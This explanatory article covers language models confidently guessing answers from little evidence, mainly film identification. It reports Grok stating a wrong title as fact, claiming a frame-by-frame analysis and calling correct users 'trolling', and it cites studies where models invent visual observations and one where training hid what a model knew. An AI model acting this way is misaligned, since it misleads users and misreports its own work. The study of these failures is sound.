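# Confident guessing by language models that have little to go on

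## What it means to guess from little evidence

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, and in many current versions images or video, and writes text in reply. People use chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, to look things up, including the names of films they half remember or have seen a few seconds of. The chatbot will usually give a title. It may do so even when dozens of films fit the description or the right film was not in the model's training material, and the reply tends to read the same either way. The same thing happens with birthdays, book titles and news photographs. Films are a convenient example because there is normally one right title and anybody can check it.

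Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions under posts on X. On 5 July 2025, a user there posted a GIF from the 2015 science-fiction film *The Hunger Games: Mockingjay – Part 2*. The GIF shows mutated creatures swarming over a man in a sewer and killing him. When other users asked what the clip came from, Grok answered *Aftersun*, a quiet 2022 drama about a father on holiday with his daughter. ComicBook.com's *Twitter AI Grok Can’t Correctly Identify Movies (And It’s a Problem)* reports that Grok told people who gave the right title that they were "trolling". When they asked for its reasons, it described Paul Mescal, the star of *Aftersun*, "dancing frantically under strobe lights", but there is no dancing in the clip. The news site LatestLY collected more of Grok's replies, including one that placed the clip about an hour and 28 minutes into *Aftersun* and another that claimed a frame-by-frame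 analysis.

The ComicBook.com journalist conjectured that the title came from the handle of the clip's poster, @ftersuns. Grok denied this when a user suggested it, but the denial is weak evidence, since the same reply also described the clip as a "poignant father-daughter moment". CinemaBlend's *X’s Grok AI Misidentified A Hunger Games Scene For Aftersun* mentions another possible cue, a slight resemblance between Mescal and Sam Claflin, whose character the creatures kill.

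Some evidence suggests that a model could lean on nearby text in this way. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Movie Buffs?*, Bretti, Mettes and van Noord (2026) had four small models choose a film's director, genre, budget and country from lists of options. On the larger of their two collections, with 8,687 clips, the models' average F1 scores (a measure out of 100 that penalizes both wrong and missed labels) ranged from 36 to 42 with only text about the film, and from 21 to 27 with only a clip. But that text could include the title and cast, which deserve more weight than a username. The result makes the journalist's conjecture more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

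A few months earlier, in February 2025, an image spread on X that seemed to show masked men with axes breaking into a hospital in Birmingham, England. When users asked where the image came from, Grok named different films on different occasions, including *The Strangers*, *The Purge* and *The Dark Knight Rises*. According to Full Fact's *Image of masked men carrying axes is not a real photo* (2025), the image carried an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools leave in pictures they make or alter. Full Fact found no matching scene in *The Dark Knight Rises*, but allowed that somebody might have used AI to adapt a film still. People were guessing too, and The London Economic repeated, as a correction of Musk, the claim that the image was just a scene from a Batman film.

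Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Over five months from February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions about viral claims and recorded 39 major errors, many about images and clips. In one, ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of a soldier. The count does not give an error rate, and the companies dispute how well the trial reflects ordinary use. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the image or video files.

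### What can be missing

OpenAI's objection matters beyond that one trial because it raises the question of what information the model had. Sometimes the problem is missing information, meaning that the request does not contain enough to single out one answer, whatever the model knows. If someone asks for "the film where a father takes his daughter on holiday", *Aftersun* fits, but so do plenty of others, and even a critic who had seen every film ever made could only guess which one was meant.

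When knowledge is missing, the request contains enough information to determine one answer, but the model never learned that answer or cannot recall it. Suppose a user uploads a whole scene from a film that came out last month, with the actors' faces in plain view, and asks for its title. Anyone who has seen the film can name it, but a model cannot do so from memory if the film came out after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

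Some questions rest on a false premise because the thing they ask about does not exist. The question of which film the Birmingham picture came from probably has no answer, so a better memory or a sharper copy of the picture would not help. A model can also err by rejecting a true premise. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) records Grok insisting that a real photograph of the fire was made with AI.

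Missing details in a question and gaps in a model's knowledge need different remedies. If a user is trying to identify a film, remembering one more detail can narrow the options, but it doesn't help when the model has no information about the film. A web search may find a film that is new to the model, but still leave fifty films about a father and daughter on holiday to choose from.

It is hard to say which of these lay behind the *Aftersun* answer. Missing knowledge seems unlikely, because Grok correctly named the Hunger Games sequel when people showed it longer clips and other images from the same scene. The GIF contained enough for human viewers, so the user's screen wasn't missing information either. But neither xAI nor the press reports established what reached the model. If it received only the text of the post, it had a username and a joke about a work that nobody talks about, which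 fits thousands of films. Whether information was missing therefore depends on what the model received, which may be less than the user saw.

Measured success rates combine failures caused by too little evidence with failures caused by the model's own limits. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026), models had to name a film from five of its frames, at ten evenly spaced points in each film. Gemini 3 Flash gave the right title 28.4% of the time, GPT-5-mini 3.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 2.1%. These are small, cheap models, and the scoring accepted only an exact match with the film's IMDb title, so the figures probably understate what they recognised. Some of the failures must come from frames that nobody could identify, such as a corridor or a car at night. But such frames would affect every model equally, so they do not explain why Gemini succeeded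 more than eight times as often as the others. That gap must come from differences in what the models learned, how well they read pictures, or how they phrase a title.

It can be especially hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether the model lacks knowledge or the question rests on a false premise. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented concepts, and they respond to these much as they do to real but rare ones. A model that knows almost nothing about an obscure film is in much the same position as one asked about a film that was never made.

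### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step, the model uses all the text and images in front of it to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Engineers can reduce the randomness until the software always picks the most likely token, but chatbots usually keep some of it.

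The same question can get different answers because of sampling. Kalai and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three are wrong (the real date is in autumn), yet any one of them alone looks like a fact that the model had stored. Sampling may also explain why Grok's titles for the Birmingham picture changed, though users will also have worded their questions differently.

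The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The model learns grammar, the plots of well-known films, and the shape of an exchange in which one person asks for a title and another supplies it.

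Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In one common method, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In another, a program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the code that the model wrote, and rewards the model if the answer or code passes. Neither method, in its plain form, takes account of how sure the model was. Human ratings can even encourage overconfidence because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the reward model learns that preference.

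This process doesn't put the probability into the reply. Suppose a model is identifying the films that two clips come from, with invented numbers. For the first clip, one film has 95% of the probability. For the second, the leading film has 8%, and many others are close behind. If the model samples the leading title both times, the user reads "This is from" followed by a title in each case. The sentence is fluent because the model learned grammar in pretraining, and a wrong title is as grammatical as the right one.

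The details that follow a guessed title can make the guess more misleading. The model computes each later token from text that now includes the title, so after "The clip is from *Aftersun*", the likely continuations are facts about *Aftersun*, such as its director, its star, the holiday and the dance. The strobe lights in Grok's explanation do belong to the climax of that film. A reader takes such details for observations of the clip, but they may only follow from the first guess. This is how a reply like Grok's can arise, but it has not been tested as an account of what happened inside Grok.

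*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models asked about an image they had not received described one anyway. The descriptions were not noticeably different from those the models wrote when they had a real image. Even a correct answer could rest on invented visual details. Because the output alone does not reveal this behaviour, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses to the same question with and without the image.

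A model can write "probably" or "I'm not certain", but these words are also tokens, produced by the same steps as the title. They inform the reader only if they appear more often when the answer is wrong.

### Hallucination, confidence, calibration and abstention

What Grok produced is usually called a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement by a model that is false or that nothing available to it supports. Under this definition, a model that names a film without having received the image is hallucinating even if it guesses correctly. Critics dislike the word because it suggests a mind that perceives things, and Kalai and colleagues, who use it, concede that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience. Some prefer "confabulation", a neurological term for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. That term is closer to the behaviour, but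 it also borrows from human illness, and "hallucination" remains standard in research.

A model's confidence is the probability that it gives, or is taken to give, to its answer being right. This differs from the probability it gives to the next token. A model asked for a title may give a probability near 1 to "The" as the next token, but only a low probability to each of the many titles that begin with "The".

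A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Similarly, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, not from a single forecast or film title. A perfectly calibrated model can still be wrong almost every time, as when it picks birthdays at random and gives each a confidence of 1 in 365.

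Abstention means saying that one does not know, or that the evidence is insufficient, instead of giving a definite answer. The instruction in the birthday test was to respond only if the model knew the answer, and so to abstain if it did not. DeepSeek-V3 did not follow this instruction three times.

Other requests call for a guess. *DIS-CO* (2025) tests whether a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images or video as input) had copyrighted films in its training data. It shows the model a frame and instructs it to guess the film and return only the name. If the model abstained, the test would lose the evidence it needs. Someone trying to remember a film from childhood may also want a guess, since a wrong title takes a minute to check against a trailer and may jog their memory.

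A guess is a fault only when it is stated with more certainty than the evidence supports. If Grok had said "It might be *Aftersun*, but I can't make out the clip", the guess would have been poor but harmless. Instead, it stated the title as fact, claimed to have checked the clip frame by frame, and dismissed the people who had the right answer. A model can also stay certain by giving a less detailed answer. "Sometime in autumn" is a true answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, and a model with grounds for the season but not the day could give it without hedging.

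## Work out how far the clues settle the answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to name a film but remembers only one scene, in which a man reads a letter on a beach in the rain. The request, films and numbers in this example are all invented. Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real request, but invented ones make it possible to calculate how good the best answer could be.

The calculation uses two numbers for each film. The first is the film's share of requests, meaning the fraction of people trying to identify a half-remembered film who are looking for this one. Film A is popular and has a share of 0.02. Film B has 0.005, film C has 0.002, and all other films together have the remaining 0.973. The second is the chance that someone looking for the film would describe it this way. For A it is 0.10, because the beach scene is a small part of the film and most people remember something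 else. It is 0.20 for B and 0.30 for C, where the scene matters more. For the other films it averages 0.002, since few of them have such a scene.

Bayes' rule combines the two numbers into the probability of each film given the clue:

P(film | clue) = P(film) × P(clue | film) ÷ P(clue)

For A, the top of the fraction is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. For B it is 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001, for C it is 0.002 × 0.30 = 0.0006, and for the others it is 0.973 × 0.002 = 0.001946. These four products add up to 0.005546, which is P(clue), the share of all requests that contain this description. Dividing each product by that total gives probabilities of 36% for A, 18% for B, 11% for C and 35% for the others.

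Out of a million requests, 20,000 would be for film A, and 2,000 of those would mention the letter on the beach. Across all the films, 5,546 requests would mention it, and film A's 2,000 are 36% of that total. The last two columns of the table add a second clue, that the film was in black and white.

| Film | Requests per million | Mention the letter on the beach | Probability | Also say black and white | Probability |
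|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 2,000 | 36.1% | 100 | 8.0% |
| B | 5,000 | 1,000 | 18.0% | 900 | 71.7% |
| C | 2,000 | 600 | 10.8% | 60 | 4.8% |
| All others | 973,000 | 1,946 | 35.1% | 195 | 15.5% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,546 | 100% | 1,255 | 100% |

With only the first clue, the best single guess is A. Even a perfect model would be wrong 64% of the time, because the request lacks the information needed to do better. A fair reply would be "It might be A" rather than "This is A."

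Film C fits the description best, but it is only the third most likely answer because so few people ask about it. A model that considered only how well each film fits would answer C and be right 11% of the time.

### Adding a second clue

Now the user adds that the film was in black and white. The chance that somebody who has described the beach scene would add this is 0.05 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.1 on average for the others. Film B is in black and white, but A and C are in colour, so their figures are the chances that a user misremembers. Multiplying the earlier counts by these chances leaves 100 requests for A, 900 for B, 60 for C and about 195 for the rest. B rises to 72% and A falls to 8%.

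The same arithmetic is quicker with odds for any two films. Before any clue, A was four times as likely as B. The beach scene is half as likely to come up for A as for B, which cuts the odds to two to one in A's favor. Black and white is 18 times as likely for B as for A, so B ends up nine times as likely as A.

One detail has doubled the chance that the best guess is right, so it can help to ask the user for one. But the detail has to be more likely for some candidates than for others. If the user added that the man wore a coat, and this was about equally likely for every film with such a scene, the probabilities would hardly change.

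Learning that a guess was wrong can still leave the answer unclear. If the chatbot answers A after the first clue and the user says no, the 2,000 requests for A drop out and 3,546 remain. B's share rises from 18% to only 28%, and the unnamed others now account for 55%. If the chatbot then answers B with the same assurance, it is making a worse guess than its first.

A model can also become overconfident by leaving films out. Suppose it has never learned of B and considers only A and C. After both clues, it would compare 100 requests with 60 and give A a probability of 62.5%, when the right figure is 8%. The clues were good enough to make B the likely answer, so the error comes from missing knowledge. The model couldn't have included B, but it could have reserved some probability for films it hadn't considered or didn't know.

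### What people remember of a film

For real requests, somebody would have to estimate the two numbers from data. The best evidence about the second, how people describe the films they are looking for, comes from work on tip-of-the-tongue requests, in which a person tries to name something they only partly remember. Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval*, studied I Remember This Movie, a website where people describe a film and other visitors suggest titles. They split 1,000 requests into 8,030 sentences and labelled what each sentence was about.

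People mostly described things they had seen. About 37% of sentences described a scene, 27% an object and 18% a type of place, such as a castle. Release dates came up in 5%, and a real person connected with the film in about 1%. Just under 5% were about visual style, which includes whether the film was in black and white, so a user will often not mention this unless asked. A request that describes only one scene on a beach is fairly typical in kind, though most people on the site wrote more than one sentence.

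About a tenth of the sentences described the occasion when the person watched the film. One person had seen it around 2006, which they knew because they had watched *Hard Candy* at about the same time. Another had been so young that their parents switched it off. The first detail means that the film came out no later than about 2006, and the second suggests that it wasn't a children's film, but a system needs some knowledge of the world to make these inferences. People also reported failed searches, such as going through all the films of Kevin Bacon and Gary Sinise. These reports rule out candidates and suggest that the film isn't a famous one that a simple search would have found, so the shares in a calculation like the one above should not just follow box-office popularity.

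About 35% of sentences expressed some uncertainty, as in "I think either French or German, but I could be wrong". A hedged clue should count for less than a firm one. In the invented example, a user who says "I think it was black and white" is more likely to be misremembering a colour film, so A's chance for that clue should be above 0.05. Raising it to 0.25 would lower B from 72% to 54% and put A at 30%.

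It is much harder to say how often such memories are false. Arguello and colleagues cite a count by Hagen and colleagues, who found wrong information in 240 of 2,755 questions on Yahoo! Answers, or about 9%. An asker might name the wrong actor, for example. But most of those questions were about finding a website again, so the rate for films could be quite different. Arguello and colleagues also describe a laboratory study by Furman and colleagues, which tested people three hours to nine months after they watched a half-hour film. Accuracy and confidence both fell with time, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that people have some sense of when their memory is poor.

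Arguello and colleagues kept only the requests for which the asker had confirmed a correct answer, because otherwise they couldn't be sure that the film existed. This was sensible for studying how people describe films, but it removed the requests that nobody could settle, where a confident answer does the most harm. The remaining requests all contained enough clues for somebody to identify the film, so the data don't show how common requests without enough clues are.

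### How well systems do when there is one answer

Tests of search systems on these requests have the same gap, because a test needs a correct answer to score against. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, and in this one nine groups entered 32 systems or versions of systems. For each of 622 requests, each system had to rank up to 1,000 articles from a collection of 6.4 million Wikipedia articles.

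The film requests from I Remember This Movie were harder on average than the others. In one, the user recalls a black-and-white clip of two people running about in a horse costume and escaping on a bicycle, in an "unknown charlie chaplin sort of movie". The answer is *Another Fine Mess*, a Laurel and Hardy short. A system that took the mention of Chaplin literally would search the wrong filmography, but the costume and the bicycle narrow the possibilities a lot.

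The organisers collected other requests by showing people pictures until they recognised something they couldn't name. Many of these requests were easy, perhaps because people were accurately describing a picture they had just seen. Language models wrote another 300 requests from summaries of Wikipedia articles, and these were also easier than the website's film requests. A system that does well on these easier requests may do worse with somebody's memory of a film from childhood.

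The best entry had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63. This measure is 1 when the right article comes first, ½ when it comes second, ⅓ when it comes third and so on, averaged over all requests, so the system put the right article first at most 63% of the time. The right article was somewhere among its thousand results for about 90% of requests. The better of the organisers' two standard keyword-matching systems scored 0.111, and a version of keyword matching labelled hedge-aware scored 0.114, so taking account of the user's uncertainty made little difference there.

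Some of the entries may have benefited from memorized answers. The entrants could state for only 11 of the 32 entries that the test requests had not been in the training data. A model trained on the original forum thread, including the answer, doesn't need to work anything out from the clues.

*Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (Kannappan, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes BLUR, a test of 573 questions about things people had struggled to name, including films, books, songs and places. The researchers tried to make sure that each question had only one answer. One person wrote down what they could recall and then tracked the answer down. A second person tried to find it using only the description and a web browser. If the two answers matched, the question went into the test. If not, the second person saw the right answer and the steps that led to it, and the question was kept only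 if they agreed that they had made a mistake.

People got 98% of the final questions right on the first attempt. That figure is partly due to the selection, which removed questions when the second person failed and didn't accept the answer, but it shows that the clues were sufficient for someone who could search. The systems, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did much worse. The best, a web-searching program from Hugging Face built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 56%. OpenAI's o1 got 49% without searching, by piecing the answer together from what it had learned in training. Typing the question into a search engine and reading the first page of results gave 4%.

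In one BLUR question, the user had visited a bank in Ibadan, Nigeria, couldn't recall its name, and attached a photograph of a building opposite it. ChatGPT gave the name and full address of a branch of First Bank. The bank was actually a branch of Zenith Bank. The human checker found it in under 16 minutes by matching the photograph to a bus terminal and looking across the street in Google Street View. The clues were enough to identify the bank, but ChatGPT still guessed. The full address made the guess look researched, and some research had taken place, since the reply mentioned an image analysis and a map search.

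Nearly every miss on BLUR was therefore avoidable, unlike the 64% error in the beach example, which was due to missing information. Neither BLUR nor the TREC requests can show what a system does when the clues don't settle the answer, because their makers removed such requests.

### Recognising a frame

An exact frame normally comes from only one film, so a viewer with a perfect memory of every film could name the film even if the frame showed only wet sand. A written description of the same frame might fit hundreds of films. In practice, whether a frame is enough depends on what the viewer remembers.

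*DIS-CO* tests whether copyrighted films were in a model's training data. Its collection, MovieTection, has 140 frames from each of 100 films, with a detailed caption for every frame. Some of the films came out before the models' training cutoffs and some after. The collection separates main frames, which show the leading characters or important moments, from neutral frames, which show things like scenery, objects or people in the background. A model can identify a film from a main frame because it recognizes a famous face or because the same image was on the poster. Neutral frames are a stricter test of whether the model remembers the film itself.

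GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in 2024, gave the right title for 33.8% of the neutral frames from older films and 0.2% of those from films released after its training cutoff. The two groups of frames would look much alike to a person who knew none of the films, but the model had a chance to learn the older films and not the newer ones.

The model could have used what it learned in two ways. It could have recognized the frame, because it had seen that frame or others from the same film and connected them with the title. Or it could have inferred the title from what the picture shows, such as a uniform, a style of lighting or a make of car, in which case it may only have read about the film. The 0.2% doesn't separate recognition from inference, because a model can't infer a title it has never heard of.

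A second version of the test gets around this by supplying four titles to choose from. GPT-4o was right 41% of the time on the films it could not have seen, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it could infer something. Someone who ruled out one wrong option half the time and two the other half, then picked at random from the rest, would do about as well. Ruling out one gives 33% and ruling out two gives 50%, which average just under 42%. Trailers and announcements from before the cutoff may also have helped with a few of the films.

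The difference between 0.2% and 41% comes largely from the options. They give each of four films a starting share of 25% and every other film zero, so even a weak clue can lift one of the four well above the rest. In the beach example, too, the first clue alone would give A 56% instead of 36% if the user could truthfully say that the film was A, B or C. A multiple-choice score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do when a user just asks for the title.

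Human results suggest that it is hard to infer a film from a single frame, even when the title is familiar. In *DIS-CO*'s human test, participants named the film for 19.0% of frames from films they had seen and 2.3% of frames from films they hadn't. They will have heard of many of the unseen films, and could have known the actors or watched the trailer. If models are at all similar, most of GPT-4o's 33.8% is recognition. But models may differ, since they have read far more about films than any person and could infer more from a small visual hint.

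These people had watched the film and were still right on only 19.0% of the frames. By the same reasoning, knowing that a film was in a model's training data would not be a good reason to trust the model to name it from a single frame.

Accuracy rose when the models received more frames from the same film. This is expected, because each extra frame, like any second clue, can rule out candidates that the earlier ones did not. The gain is probably smaller when the frames come from one scene, since five pictures of the same stretch of beach give little more information than one.

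A screenshot of the man and his letter is therefore more useful than memory alone, provided the model can recognize the film. If it can't, it has only the visible content to work from, and the screenshot is little more useful than a good description.

### What models take from a clip

All of this assumes that the model reads the picture correctly, which newer results on small, downloadable models give reason to doubt. Bretti and colleagues, whose comparison of text with clips came up in connection with Grok, tested four models. With only a clip to go on, the models had F1 scores between 36 and 46 for genre, but between 11 and 23 for the director and between 9 and 16 for the country of production. Genre and country had a comparable number of possible answers, so different odds of guessing correctly don't fully explain the gap between them. A giant robot walking towards a city is evidence of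 science fiction, but little in a typical clip shows who directed the film. The researchers suspect that training data also play a part, because people writing about a film discuss its genre more directly than its country.

This suggests that a model may have good grounds for saying "a science-fiction film, probably with a large budget" but none for naming a title or a director.

The same researchers asked the models to describe 321 clips as if they were the director. Another language model compared these descriptions with what the real directors had said in recorded commentaries. The four models scored between 82 and 90 out of 100 on a measure of hallucinated statements, where higher is worse. This standard is severe, because directors talk about their intentions and may not mention details that are plainly on the screen. But statements about what could be seen had the highest hallucination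 rates.

A film scholar who reviewed descriptions of seven other clips found more specific errors. In one clip, surgeons turn into aliens and a woman flies. The model described a dim blue operating theatre, getting the lighting right but leaving out the aliens and the flying. It praised the use of slow motion in another clip that had none. A model that tried to identify the first film from its own description would be working from the wrong clues. It would look for a hospital drama, and applying Bayes' rule perfectly would only make it more confident in the wrong genre.

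These models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the leading commercial models may detect much more in a clip. Seven clips and one reviewer are also too few to establish how common such errors are.

### Wrong titles and refusals

GPT-4o failed to name the film for about two thirds of the neutral frames from older films and nearly all of those from newer ones. *DIS-CO* reports these results as accuracy, so a miss may be either a wrong title or a refusal to give one. That distinction matters most for judging unwarranted certainty. If two models were each shown 1,000 frames from films released after the cutoff, one might name a wrong film for 998 of them, and the other might say 998 times that it didn't recognise the picture. Both would score 0.2%, although the second had done almost exactly what it should.

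In principle, the individual answers could settle which of these GPT-4o resembled. AIMS's *DIS-CO (MovieTection)*, a page in a Stanford University collection of test results, lists four models' answers to 28,000 items, which are the frames and their captions. But the page scores correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0, so a wrong title and a refusal get the same mark, and somebody would have to sort the answers by their wording. The sorted figures would still need careful interpretation, because *DIS-CO*'s instruction to guess would account for some of the wrong titles.

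BLUR has the same problem on a smaller scale. Kannappan and colleagues observed that Perplexity Pro, a search product, ran one search and said it couldn't answer if the right item wasn't in the results. Other systems stopped at the first item that met some of the conditions and gave that as the answer. Perplexity scored 27%, well below the best system's 56%, but some of its misses were admissions that it couldn't answer, which earned no credit.

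A refusal also does not prove that a model lacks the answer. *DIS-CO* trained a model to withhold the title of one animated film, and the model then withheld the titles of other animated films that looked similar. It had apparently learned to hold back on any picture with a certain appearance. This is a problem for *DIS-CO*'s purpose, because a developer could use such training to hide what a model had seen. It also leads to false abstention, which is abstaining on a question that the model could have answered. A user who asked about one of the similar films would get no title and could not tell that the model had known it before the training.

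## Test a model on questions whose evidence has been removed

A test of unwarranted certainty needs some questions that the model can't answer from what it receives. To make them, researchers often take a question with a known answer and create a second version without the evidence that settles it. In the beach example, the complete version might include the names of two actors who made only one film together, film B. Without those names, even the best guess, film A, would be right only 36% of the time.

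A model that states a film title as fact for the stripped copy is guessing, and one that declines to name a film for the complete copy has made a false abstention. A test therefore needs to measure both abstention recall, which is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and the false abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.

A model's abstention rates on stripped and complete questions are each misleading without the other. Suppose two models each receive 100 pairs. The first abstains on 80 of the stripped copies and 70 of the complete ones, and the second abstains on 50 stripped copies and 2 complete ones. The first has the higher abstention recall, but it abstains on most questions whether or not the evidence is present. Its two rates differ by only 10 points, compared with 48 for the second model. Because the copies in each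 pair differ only in the missing evidence, harder subjects in one set can't explain these differences.

### Written questions without their context

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and sorts the reasons for abstaining into six scenarios. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, some are about facts that changed after the model's training, and some are matters of opinion. In the other two scenarios, the context lacks a necessary fact or the user's meaning is unclear. For example, one question about how much medicine to give a dog includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

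The maths and science questions come closest to matched pairs. The researchers took problems from three popular tests, kept those with some text before the final question, and made a second copy of each with that text deleted. A problem about a shop's stock might shrink to "How many boxes are left?" They did the same with MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, by deleting everything about the patient.

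Deleting the context does not always make a question unanswerable. The researchers had planned to include Natural Questions, a collection of web searches, but dropped it after reading some examples and finding that many could be answered without the accompanying text.

Average abstention recall was 71% for the best of the 20 models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, and 69% for GPT-4o. Recall varied widely between datasets. It was nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions, which includes questions about the future, but near zero on MediQ, where models kept choosing a diagnosis or treatment for a patient they knew nothing about. False abstention was rare on most datasets.

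Larger models were hardly any better. Meta's Llama 3.1 had an average recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall fell from 66% to 46% in one case and from 71% to 43% in the other. The researchers report a drop of 24%, which seems to mean the average fall of 24 percentage points. Both reasoning models were slightly more accurate on answerable questions, but on the stripped ones they often made up the missing context and solved the resulting problem. Their intermediate steps sometimes expressed doubt that the final answer left out.

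Two pairs of models are limited evidence, and the same study found smaller differences elsewhere. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's. The researchers also tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, lowered average recall from 67% to 66% in the larger model and from 53% to 51% in the smaller one. Training of this kind may therefore reduce abstention only a little, and something else about the first two models may explain their much larger drops.

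### Frames missing from a video

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Two tests from 2026 include newer models and remove evidence from videos instead of text.

A vision-language model usually receives only a sample of a long video's frames. Sixty-four frames from an hour of film is about one a minute, so the sample would usually miss a letter that stays on screen for ten seconds. *VirtueBench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this limit to create unanswerable questions. It has 1,328 questions about 901 videos, with each video sampled at up to five levels, from 64 to 1,024 frames. Annotators looked at every sample and recorded either the answer or that the frames didn't provide enough information. The same question could be unanswerable with 64 frames and answerable with 1,024.

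The models' instructions were to rely only on the frames and not to guess. The table gives results at 64 frames for six of the 25 models.

| Model | Refused when the frames were insufficient | Right when the frames were sufficient | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.2% | 30.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 45.7% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.0% | 59.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.5% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
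| GPT-5-chat | 19.8% | 61.7% | 45.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.8% | 42.5% | 26.3% |

InternVL3.5-14B almost never refused to answer, although the instructions forbade guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-72B refused most often but got only 30% of the answerable questions right. Some of its errors on those questions were probably refusals, but Yu and colleagues don't count these separately from wrong answers, so it isn't clear how many.

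The overall figure counts a correct refusal as a right answer, so it depends heavily on how many questions are unanswerable. Judging by the published rates, about 38% were unanswerable at 64 frames, and GPT-4o beat GPT-5. At 256 frames the share was about 22%, and GPT-5 led 60% to 50%. The smaller share of unanswerable questions would have reversed the order even if both models' rates had stayed as they are in the table. Somebody choosing a model for film requests would need both rates and an estimate of how many requests are unanswerable.

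One question in the test is how many grandsons the founder of Gucci had. With 64 frames, too little of the video's family tree was visible to count them, but GPT-5 gave the right number anyway, probably from general knowledge. This broke the test's rule that the model use only the frames, though the answer would have helped a user who just wanted to know. Qwen3-VL-32B made the opposite mistake and refused to answer even with 1,024 frames, which showed the whole tree.

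### Hidden and unfinished events

General knowledge is less of a problem with newly made videos. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses videos made with MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A model may know a lot about bouncing balls, but it can't already know where a ball landed in a new video.

The test has 1,404 pairs, each consisting of a control, which the model can answer, and a void, which it can't. In 202 of the voids, a wall hides the outcome. In another 500, the video stops before an unpredictable event is over. For example, the question asks for the colour of a die's top face, but the die is still tumbling when the video ends. The other 702 pairs keep the video and change the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear in it.

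Pramono and colleagues combine the results in a Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, or PECS:

PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention recall − false abstention)

Accuracy here is the share of controls that the model answers correctly. The "max" turns a negative difference into zero. A model that always abstains scores zero because its abstention recall and false abstention rate are both 1. A model that never abstains also scores zero. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure calibration in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't use the model's stated confidence.

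On the videos with hidden outcomes, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 73.9% of the controls correctly. It abstained on 44.1% of the voids and 2.6% of the controls. Its score is 0.739 × (0.441 − 0.026), or about 0.307. The published value is 0.306, and the difference probably comes from rounding and averaging over three runs.

The same calculation does not reproduce the overall results. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall accuracy of 63.4%, abstention recall of 49.4% and false abstention rate of 1.5% would give about 0.304, but its published overall score is 0.292. The scores differ because the researchers calculated PECS separately for four datasets, getting 0.306, 0.293, 0.222 and 0.347, and then took the average.

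That 0.292 was the highest score among the 16 models under the standard prompt, which did not mention abstaining. PECS cannot exceed accuracy, so Gemini 2.5 Flash could have scored at most 0.634 even if it had abstained perfectly. GPT-5, set to reason at length, abstained on only 10% of the voids, and GPT-5 Mini on 3%.

The models abstained more often on faulty questions than on questions about a missing part of a video. The wording of a faulty question often reveals the problem, whereas an unfinished video looks normal until someone asks how it ends. The reported typical difference of about four times comes from an earlier evaluation, and some of the gaps are smaller in the later results. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 24.5% of the unfinished videos in the earlier evaluation and 42.7% in the later one, compared with 69.9% of the faulty questions about the same kinds of scene. The gap remained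 wide for the larger Qwen3-VL Instruct, which abstained on 11.6% of the unfinished videos and 82.3% of the faulty questions.

When models answered a question despite the missing evidence, they usually supported the answer with something they could not have seen. The researchers classified about 100 such answers from each of six models and found invented observations in 87% to 99% of them. For example, a claim to have seen which way a ball rolled behind a wall would count as an invented observation. Models in *MIRAGE* made similar inventions, but here the models had received part of the evidence.

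### Whether reasoning helps

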